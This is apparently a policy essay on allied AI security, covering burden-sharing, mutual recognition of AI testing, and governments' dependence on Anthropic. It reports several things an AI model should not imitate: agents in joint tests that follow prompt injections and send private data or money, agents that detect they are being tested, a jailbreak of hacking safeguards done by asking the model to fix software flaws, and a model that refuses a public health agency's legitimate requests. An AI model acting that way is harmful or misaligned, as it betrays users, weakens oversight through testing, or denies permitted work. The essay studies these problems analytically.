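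Aid can end up funding other spending, whether it is given as money or as protection. Suppose the weakest member has an income of 6, and its satisfaction is the level of protection multiplied by its spending on everything else. It therefore spends 3 on protection. Its allies are all at 8 or above and are willing to spend 4 to help it. If they give it money, it has 10 to spend and puts 5 into protection. If they provide 4 units of protection instead, it cuts its own contribution from 3 to 1, and the level is again 5. In both cases, half of the aid pays for something other than protection.

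Aid in kind has an advantage if the allies can supply protection more cheaply than the member can. If their 4 buys 8 units, the member stops paying for protection, but its level still reaches 8. This is plausible for AI security, where a state with experienced staff could secure a partner's data centre for less than the partner would have to pay. But the partner would have to let foreign specialists into one of its most sensitive buildings.

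The United States had to pay its own telephone operators when it decided to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their networks. Many small rural operators had bought the equipment because it was cheap, and they couldn't afford to replace it. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020, but the operators' eligible costs came to almost $5 billion, and Congress didn't provide the rest until the end of 2024. In the meantime, some of the equipment stayed in use.

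Donors also have to agree on who pays. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) models firms that can either share the cost of securing a whole network or guard their own connections. If each firm knows only its own costs and precautions, all of them have a reason to join the scheme. If firms can see what the others are doing, no way of dividing the costs may keep everyone in, because a firm can stay out and still benefit from the protection the rest pay for. This is a problem for governments that want both inspections and cost-sharing, since inspections could show a member how much its partners will do without it.

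### Exclusion

Members can also refuse to deal with a partner whose security is too weak. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that airlines could turn away bags from any airline that doesn't screen them. This refusal would give the careless airline a reason to start screening, and it would protect the others even if that airline changed nothing.

For AI, exclusion has this double effect only while the careless member still depends on the others. An alliance can withhold next year's model from a state with poor security, but it can't take back the copy the state already has, and expulsion may give the state even less reason to guard that copy.

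The threat may also not be believable. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that an alliance usually loses from driving a member out, especially if the common enemy then gains from it. They think this often gives small allies the better bargaining position. A large member values the alliance more, so it would lose more by carrying out its threat.

The dispute over Huawei is a good test of threats to withhold intelligence. In February 2019 the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said the United States would not be able to share information with countries that put Huawei equipment into critical systems. The US ambassador in Berlin gave Germany a similar warning in March. Britain nevertheless decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its new mobile networks. The United States objected strongly but did not publicly end its intelligence-sharing with Britain.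 If it had, it would also have lost British intelligence.

Britain reversed its decision six months later. It banned purchases of new Huawei equipment for these networks from the end of 2020 and told operators to remove what they had already installed by 2027. The government said it acted because a US rule of May 2020 had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, so British security officials could no longer vouch for its products. Many members of the governing party had also opposed the original decision, so the causes are hard to separate. But the threat to withhold intelligence had not been enough by itself, and Britain changed course only after the United States used its control over chip technology that Huawei needed. Germany took until 2024 to agree with its operators on removing Chinese components from the core of their networks.

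### Limiting what each member holds

An alliance can reduce its dependence on weak members by giving them less to protect. If three members hold copies of a model instead of ten, and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach falls from 18.3% to 5.9%.

Having fewer holders also makes each one more willing to protect its copy. Kunreuther and Heal make this point about fires in blocks of flats, where a resident has more reason to install sprinklers if fewer neighbours' fires could spread to their flat. In the network example, a holder whose protection costs 150 would protect its copy even if two other holders did nothing, because its limit would be 162. With nine such holders, its limit would fall to 77 and it would not protect its copy.

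The drawback is that members without a copy have to reach the model through the holder's computers, and the holder could cut them off in a dispute. Some may build or buy a model outside the arrangement. If they guard it badly, the alliance has the same problem as before and less influence over the member responsible.

Limits also work only for things members don't already have, so they would do nothing about open-weight models or about a member whose own companies develop frontier models.

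### Treaties

Caparrós and Finus find that a treaty without payments can't raise the level of protection when members differ, but they assume that the members already trust each other. If they don't, a treaty may be useful even without payments. It can take effect only once enough members have ratified it, so no government risks paying for protection while its partners do nothing.

This works only if the treaty can't take effect until the right members join. In the tipping example, a treaty that took effect with any two members could start with the 140 and 155 members. The limit for everyone else would then be 162, so nobody else would join, and the 155 member would be paying more than its limit of 146. A treaty that took effect only once the 190 member joined would bring in everyone.

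Naming the states that must ratify a treaty is risky because any one of them can then block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China are among them and have signed the treaty, but neither has ratified it, and it has never entered into force.

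## Whether one state can rely on another's testing

Suppose two allies, A and B, run the same satellite image through their own AI models. A's model identifies an object under a camouflage net as a missile launcher, and B's identifies it as a fuel truck. The coalition's commander has ten minutes to decide whether to strike it. Each government has tested its own model and is satisfied with it, but the commander doesn't know what either test involved.

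If A's model recognises 95% of launchers and B's recognises 60%, those rates alone don't tell a commander which to believe when A's model reports a launcher and B's reports a truck. The commander also needs to know how often each model mistakes a truck for a launcher. Suppose one in ten objects like this is a launcher, and B's model makes that mistake 2% of the time. The chance that the object is a launcher is then 81% if A's model makes the mistake 1% of the time, but only 18% if A's model makes it 20% of the time.

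This calculation assumes that the two models make mistakes independently. They may make the same mistakes if both governments adapted the same company's model or trained on the same commercial images, so the commander should then be less reassured when they agree.

The table shows what else the commander would want to know about each model.

| Information | How it could explain the disagreement |
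|---|---|
| Training data | One model may have seen few launchers in snow, or learned from wrongly labelled images |
| Test conditions | If the test images came from the same batch as the training images, the measured accuracy is too high |
| Version | An update since the test may have changed the error rates |
| Limits | The model may be unreliable at night, or with a different sensor |
| Who tested it | A developer has more reason than an outsider to choose an easy test |

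The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), a risk guide from a European working group on military AI, lists climate, daylight, and sensor position and resolution as ways in which test data can differ from the real world. It also points out that a system may be highly confident in a wrong answer, so the commander can't settle the matter by checking each model's confidence.

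Nobody can collect all this in ten minutes. The allies need to have exchanged it beforehand, in a form that both believe.

### Three ways to get the information

**B can repeat A's tests.** This option takes the most work. If each of NATO's 32 members had one model and tested every other member's, they would need 992 sets of tests, and would have to redo 31 of them whenever a member updated its model. If the members accepted each other's results, 32 sets would be enough.

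To repeat the tests, B also needs access to A's model. With enough queries, B might be able to reconstruct some of the training images, which could reveal what A's satellites can see. If B sends its test images to A's computers instead, A learns what B is interested in. If a company owns the model, the company has to agree too.

Even then, two honest testers can get different results from the same model because they set up the test differently. B would have to work out whether it had found a fault in A's model or in its own test.

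**A and B can test together.** They share the cost, but they first have to agree on the tasks, the software and what counts as a failure. Both see the test questions, so neither can keep them secret as a check on the other. The tests can also be too easy if the partners leave out whatever one of them finds embarrassing. Joint tests take time to organise, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results come out.

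**B can accept A's certificate.** This takes the least effort, and A has to share only a report, but B may not be able to tell a careful test from a careless one. Governments have dealt with this problem for decades, because they accept each other's certificates for IT products.

### Certificates for IT products

In the 1980s the US government tested the security of computer systems itself, under rules known as the Orange Book. *Certification and Evaluation*, by Anderson and Fuloria, reports that a vendor needed a government sponsor to get its system tested and that the process often took two or three years. Certified products were always well behind the rest of the market.

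European governments let commercial laboratories do the less demanding tests, with the vendor paying and the government supervising. This approach prevailed after the Cold War in an international standard called the Common Criteria. A vendor can have a firewall or smart card tested against a "protection profile", a document that describes the threats the product should resist. A government body issues the certificate after reading the laboratory's report.

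Governments in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement recognise each other's certificates, so a vendor doesn't have to repeat certification in every country. The arrangement had 36 participants by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some issue certificates, and the others only accept them.

The standard has seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. Since 2014, members have recognised certificates up to EAL2 and those based on protection profiles they developed together, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. The previous agreement, from 2000, went up to EAL4. If a laboratory in one member country tests a product to EAL5, other members need only treat the result as EAL2.

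At EAL2, testers look for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills and equipment could exploit, but a military coalition worries mostly about much more capable attackers. The arrangement also lets a government refuse to recognize a certificate if the product would protect classified information. It therefore provides the least assurance against capable attackers and for products that protect classified information, where allies would need it most.

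Smaller groups of states can rely more on each other's testing. Some European governments have a separate agreement that covers higher levels of testing, including the highest for products such as smart cards. They have fewer partners to trust and more experience of each other's laboratories.

### One lax laboratory

Vendors choose and pay the laboratories that test their products, so they have a reason to look for a lax one. Suppose ten laboratories test 1,000 products, 200 of which are insecure. Every secure product passes. A strict laboratory also passes 5% of the insecure ones by mistake, while a lax one passes 60%.

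| Laboratories | Where vendors of insecure products go | Insecure share of certified products |
|---|---|---|
| All ten strict | Anywhere | 1.2% |
| Nine strict, one lax | Any laboratory, at random | 2.6% |
| Nine strict, one lax | The lax one | 13% |

A lax laboratory does limited harm if vendors choose laboratories at random, but it can do much more if they know which one is lax and seek it out, as a thief looks for the worst-guarded copy of a model. Governments in a recognition arrangement have promised to treat all certificates alike, so refusing the lax laboratory's certificates would break that promise. If buyers then trust every certificate less, vendors of secure products gain less from a strict test. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business.

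The main safeguard is that a government can take away a laboratory's licence. Murdoch and his colleagues knew of no case where a government had done this. A dispute over digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel, suggests why. In the late 1990s Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for these devices were insecure. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the French then wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government let the French win rather than challenge its own laboratory and damage confidence in the whole system.

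A strict laboratory can also issue a misleading certificate if it tests the wrong thing. The IBM 4758, a device that banks used to protect encryption keys, received the highest rating under a similar American scheme. The rating covered the hardware but not the software that banks ran on it, which researchers exploited to extract the keys. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certified products depend on each other, found that some vendors responded to newly discovered flaws by narrowing what their certificates covered, instead of fixing the flaws and getting certified again.

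Sometimes a product is described as evaluated without having been certified. British banks' trade association approved card readers as "Common Criteria evaluated", although no government body had certified them. A successful attack on one was supposed to cost at least $25,000. Murdoch and his colleagues showed that a criminal could capture customers' PINs from one model by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire. They asked for the evaluation report but were refused a copy, and they couldn't find out which laboratory had written it.

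Certificates can still be useful. *Chain of trust* points out that vendors may develop their products more carefully to pass. But *sec-certs* (2023), another study of these certificates, notes that researchers have found critical flaws even in products certified at high levels, so a stricter level doesn't guarantee that a product is secure.

AI models would make some of the problems worse. Common Criteria certificates stay on the main list for five years, while a frontier model may fall behind the frontier within a year. The system already works poorly for software that changes every month. A certificate for an AI model would need to identify the exact version and expire when, or soon after, the developer changed the model.

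### What allies have built so far

NATO has plans for shared testing but nothing like the recognition arrangement, because its strategy doesn't require any ally to accept another's results. In that strategy, revised in 2024, NATO set out to create the main parts of an alliance-wide system for testing and validating AI, using test centres linked to DIANA, its programme for developing new defence technology with private firms. The strategy calls for shared standards, assessment templates and recommended practices in certification. NATO also acknowledged in it that it needs to better understand who can do the testing and how good they are.

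NATO has also drawn on MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. Trifiletti's *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise* describes two one-year teams led by MITRE staff, one on adopting AI and the other on threats to the AI systems that allies use together. More than ten countries and NATO bodies supported them. The security team built on ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of methods for attacking AI. If the work went well, it could continue as a three-year research group.

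Christina Liaghati, one of the security team's leaders, said that "the community is only as strong as its weakest link". This describes shared training data well, since one careless ally could pass poisoned images to all the others. It fits the catalogue less well, because the catalogue is closer to a best-shot good.

AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has gone further and exchanged models. In April 2023 the three countries used a drone swarm to find and track military vehicles in a trial in Wiltshire. The British government announced that they had swapped AI models during the trial and retrained them in flight. This is encouraging, but all three countries could observe the trial themselves. It would be harder for one to rely on a model that another had tested alone.

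A more basic problem is that allies may use different words for the same fault. The European Defence Agency's guide could help, because it suggests what to measure for each risk and how to reduce it. Two governments that used it could at least compare their reports. But the EU's work might not fit NATO's. The GLOBSEC US Foundation, a think tank, warns of an "unmanaged decoupling" between them, because NATO mainly wants its members' systems to work together while the EU wants more control over its own technology. Most EU countries are also in NATO, so they could have to test the same system twice.

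On 13 October 2026 the United Kingdom and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI institutes. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will share information about frontier models' abilities and risks, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, and work on compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake" of good security practices. Neither government has promised to accept the other's test results, and they are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges.

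Staff exchanges can help a state decide whether to rely on another's testing. A Canadian who had spent a year testing models in London would know how thorough the British tests were, which is hard to learn from a certificate.

### What happened when governments tested together

The best evidence on joint testing comes from several exercises run by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the pilot, members tested a model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and compared how differences in method affected the results, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a later exercise on how well models follow safety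 rules in different languages.

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that can use tools and carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States isn't on the list. The British institute led the work on hacking, and Singapore's led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

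For fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as getting hold of someone else's chat history. Others were harmless but came with a prompt injection designed to make the agent send private data or money to a third party. A third kind was easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a set of tweets when one included a password. All the tools were simulated, so the agents couldn't do real damage.

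The larger, closed-weight model behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight model in 23%. In the previous exercise, where models only had to answer questions, the best results were around 99%. The gap is large, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the exercises used different models and tasks.

These scores are less informative about the models than they look. The institutes ran each test only once. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, even if the tasks are a fair sample. Refusing an innocent task also counted as a failure, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model did harm. The institutes said their main aim was to improve the methods.

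How agents' behaviour is judged affects whether allies can accept each other's tests. In these tests, both people and two other AI models judged the behaviour. One AI judge disagreed with the people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The people counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some AI judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. If A used an AI judge and B used people, they could report very different scores for identical behaviour.

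The people also sometimes disagreed with each other about whether a task was harmful, for example when an agent sent personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Governments with different privacy laws might reasonably give different answers.

South Korea's institute also compared larger and smaller versions of several models. The larger versions were generally safer, but one did worse on fraud than its smaller version. The institute couldn't tell whether the larger model had behaved worse or the judge had marked it wrongly. The commander in the satellite example would face the same difficulty with an unexpected result from an ally.

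The exercise also took a lot of work. The institutes translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools, and some tools failed because a name had changed in the task but not in the tool. A few agents detected that they were in a simulation, so they may behave differently in real use.

Nine governments nevertheless ran a common test and published its flaws. They used mostly public test questions and didn't name the models, which avoided most of the secrecy problems. Governments that jointly tested military models would have to deal with those problems.

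### Whether a few strong institutes are enough

Methods for testing AI are a best-shot good, so a few strong institutes could in principle develop them for everybody. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement already divide the work of certification. In March 2023 the arrangement had 18 national schemes that issued certificates, and many of the other members accept them. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because it thought testing individual products was becoming less useful, but it still recognises other members' certificates.

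A few institutes can't do all the testing, however good they are. In the agent tests, the AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the institutes needed fluent speakers to find the errors. Kenya also wrote ten fraud tasks of its own. An institute in London could improve the judges, but it would need help from elsewhere to learn whether they worked in Kiswahili. Covering more languages and local conditions is closer to a total-effort good.

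Relying on one institute also means everyone shares its mistakes. If each institute misses 20% of serious flaws, three working independently would all miss the same flaw only 0.8% of the time. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because institutes often use the same public tests.

The other reason for a government to do some testing itself is that it knows how it will use the model. A 1970 report to the US Department of Defense distinguished certifying a system's design from certifying each installation, where inspectors would also look at the equipment, procedures and people in charge. Murdoch and colleagues point out that the Common Criteria cover only the design. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* tells buyers not to rely on a certificate alone but to consider other factors, such as the vendor's reputation and country of origin.

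One strong institute could measure the error rates of a model that identifies objects in satellite images and share them with allies. Each government would still have to decide what actions those rates justify. An 18% chance that an object is a missile launcher might justify sending a drone for a closer look, but hardly a strike.

A government can also check an ally's certificate without repeating all the tests. Suppose A certifies that its model misidentifies 5% of objects, but B suspects that the rate is 20% in B's snowy terrain. B could test the model on 50 of its own images whose contents it already knows, and reject the certificate if the model gets six or more wrong. B would then have a 95% chance of rejecting the certificate if the true rate is 20%, and only a 4% chance of rejecting it by mistake if the rate is 5%.

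This takes few resources, and a small country could do it if it had suitable images and someone who understood the results. It would also discourage lax testing, since a laboratory wouldn't know which certificates its foreign customers would check. But 50 images are unlikely to include the trigger for a hidden backdoor, so B would still have to trust A's testers about backdoors or ask to examine the model.

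## Governments that depend on industry-built AI

A government that wants to examine a model before relying on it usually needs permission from the company that owns it, and sometimes from that company's home state. The company knows more about the model than its customers do, and it sets the terms of sale. The home state can cut off a foreign customer even if the company wants to keep selling.

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's Claude models. In June a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer in the world, including those in allied countries.

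### How a company gains power over its customer

Economists call it information asymmetry when a seller knows more about its product than the buyer does. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's requests. Anthropic had chosen the model's safeguards, but the CDC seems to have learned what they blocked only after requests were refused. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

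Lock-in means that a customer stays with a supplier because leaving would be too hard or expensive. When President Trump told all federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. Trump gave six months to the Pentagon, which had used Claude since 2024 and had cleared Anthropic for classified work.

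Hold-up happens when a supplier waits until a customer is committed and then demands better terms. Suppose two companies each offer a tax authority a model for $50 million a year. The authority picks one and spends $30 million adapting its systems to it. Switching to the other would cost another $30 million, so the supplier can charge almost $80 million for the next year before switching becomes cheaper. A careful authority would expect this and might insist on a fixed price for several years, or adapt its systems less and get less out of the model.

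Customers can do the same to suppliers. A company that builds a special model for one government has few other buyers for it. Anthropic had built such a model, Claude Gov, for national security agencies.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Claude Gov had fewer restrictions than Anthropic's commercial model. The Pentagon could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's usage policy still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but only by contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

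In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that the law on surveillance predated what AI had made possible. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI.

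On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the resulting cases, noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

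Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump issued his instruction to federal agencies, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei about the contract and said the two sides were "very close".

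The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design restrictions into the model |

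The Washington court had already declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the risk of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war.

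The two final rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. This answers the fear that a company could hold up the military in the middle of a battle, at least once it has delivered the model.

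The Washington judges were more concerned with how Anthropic designs its models, specifically that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but did not think the law required a bad motive. The concern about design is strongest for the next model. Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, and the customer then depends on the company's choices again, although the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

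The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. It seems sensible to distinguish open restrictions from sabotage, because a customer who knows about a restriction can buy something else, a choice that a victim of sabotage doesn't have. Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point at the hearing in May, saying that the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't suit its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

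For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it. Even the designation that Lin struck down was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. The Justice Department told her court that contractors could still use Claude for their other customers, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains.

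On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had stretched a law about hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

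Parts of the US government went back to Anthropic during the dispute. News reports in the court file indicate that the National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy its new Mythos model around April, less than two months after Trump's ban. This is better evidence of dependence than anything either side argued, because the United States has more power over Anthropic than any other customer does and still wanted the product.

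Few other governments could have fought this dispute. Australia or Estonia could refuse to buy Claude, but neither could threaten the rest of Anthropic's business or order the company to supply Claude on different terms.

### What companies have promised Washington

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tries to reduce the information asymmetry. It sets up a process for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The order only encourages developers to take part, and it expressly disclaims any plan to require licences or approval for their models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Agencies had 60 days to work out the details (Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early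 government access*, 2026).

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump postponed the signing because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the technology industry. If that is right, the industry helped decide how closely the government would inspect it.

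A voluntary testing scheme can still work if refusing looks bad. Suppose five developers are about to release models, and four let the government test theirs. Customers may suspect the fifth of hiding something, which gives it a reason to agree too. This pressure is weaker if the fifth can plausibly say it didn't want to delay its launch by a month, and the pressure disappears if nobody learns who refused.

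The White House Accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is also voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The auditor could learn things that a company would not volunteer, but the accord has no legal force, so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with Trump.

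Both arrangements are between American companies and the American government. Another government that depends on industry-built AI benefits only if Washington or the auditors share their findings.

### Whether defence demand lowers safety thresholds

The Pentagon dispute gives some support to a common worry about military customers. Armed forces have a lot of money and want as few limits as possible on what they buy. If one developer insists on a limit, a rival can win the contract by dropping it, so every developer ends up with looser limits than it would have chosen.

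Anthropic agreed to restrict the Pentagon's use of its AI less than the public's, then gave up most of the remaining restrictions. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised its concerns. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety measures in that deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival that had just replaced his company. The pressure on companies to loosen restrictions will probably grow, because Trump has also ordered the military to adopt AI faster.

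The reply is that a limit on use is different from a safety threshold. Elected governments and the law should decide whether the military may use autonomous weapons, and a company should not settle this through its terms of service. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company is free to turn down the government's business, but that the military can't base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Safeguards designed for the public can also interfere with legitimate work, as the CDC found.

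Military customers may raise standards, because they check AI companies and their models more thoroughly than most commercial customers would. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for classified projects. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude also evaluate each new model without Anthropic's supervision.

The reply is convincing about who should decide, but it doesn't address Amodei's claim about reliability. A lawful use can still fail if Claude picks out the wrong targets too often. The Pentagon could have tested this by measuring how often the model made mistakes and publishing the results, or at least showing them to Anthropic. Instead, the two sides argued about a contract clause. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a large military customer can loosen contractual limits on use, but much weaker evidence about testing standards, which the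 negotiations were not about.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed an order that said it created no approval system for AI models, his government withdrew two models from sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says a letter received on 12 June barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

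Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Fortune (2026) reports that the company thought the scope of the order left it no choice, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality. Its older models stayed available.

The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time. A US official confirmed only that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic is therefore the main source for the government's reasons, and it had a clear interest in making them look weak.

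By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details, and officials explained the problem only verbally. The officials believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking. It mainly involved asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic examined a demonstration and said that it turned up a few minor, known flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

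Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them had found a jailbreak that worked for a wide range of hacking tasks. When Anthropic released the model, it said it expected that someone eventually would. It warned that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything new.

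The government may have known more than it told Anthropic. A model that finds flaws in order to fix them can also find them for an attacker, and safeguards have trouble telling the two uses apart, as Hugging Face found after its break-in. But this risk doesn't explain why the ban applied only to foreigners, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. One possible explanation is that export controls were the quickest legal tool available, and they are designed to keep technology from foreigners.

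Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that they should do so under a statute, through a transparent process and on technical grounds.

Anthropic's statement confirms that the controls began on 12 June. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June, 18 days later. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* also gives the length of the blackout as 18 days, but puts the start of the controls in "early June". Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement that it would begin to restore access the next day, 1 July. The announcement included no reason for the Commerce Department's decision.

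No contract with Anthropic would have protected a foreign government from this, because Anthropic itself opposed the order. Buying from a second American company would not have been much safer. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the White House had also limited OpenAI's latest model to a small group of approved American firms.

### Project Glasswing and the Ankara summit

Allies cared about these models because they could help defenders. In a government test, Mythos found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours. Countries without access could not use it to find weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker did, and had to hope that somebody else would find the flaws and warn them.

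Anthropic decided who could use Mythos through Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April to use the model for defensive cybersecurity. The Next Web reports that only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate the model at first, and that EU institutions openly demanded access. Anthropic widened the programme in June to around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, though it is unclear whether this happened before or after the shutdown. Foreign participants may have kept some access during the 18-day shutdown, since Glasswing began with an earlier Mythos model and the order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

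NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. The agenda had a track on new technologies, but an official told Politico beforehand that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber threats only briefly. The US State Department's cyber bureau, which was being reorganised, did not plan to send anyone. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's work on cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on, and expected them to talk privately instead.

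Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she would go to Ankara partly to reassure allies that the United States would not alienate them over access to AI. A State Department spokesperson said that every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities". For most allies, this would mean relying more on models that the US government had just shown it could switch off.

### Why dependence might bring governments together

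Governments that use the same model share its flaws. Suppose five governments use one model, and each has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw within a year. If they search independently and share what they find, the chance that all five learn of the flaw is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If each government used a different model, a warning about one would be much less useful to the other four.

They could also bargain together. Suppose ten governments each bring a company $5 million a year in profit, and they want it to guarantee 90 days' notice before cutting them off. The guarantee would cost the company $20 million a year and be worth $4 million a year to each government. If one government threatens to leave, the company risks losing only $5 million a year, so it will refuse. If five threaten to leave together, it risks losing $25 million a year, so it should agree. Chatham House's *In the face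 of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) similarly argues that earlier cyber crises show middle powers are stronger working together.

A guarantee from the company would not have helped in June, however, because a company can't promise 90 days' notice of an order it must obey the same evening. The allies would have to get that promise from the US government. They have something to bargain with, since American developers rely on foreign talent, chip-making and customers. But few allies could withhold these without harming themselves, and the United States also defends most of them.

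### Why it might keep them apart

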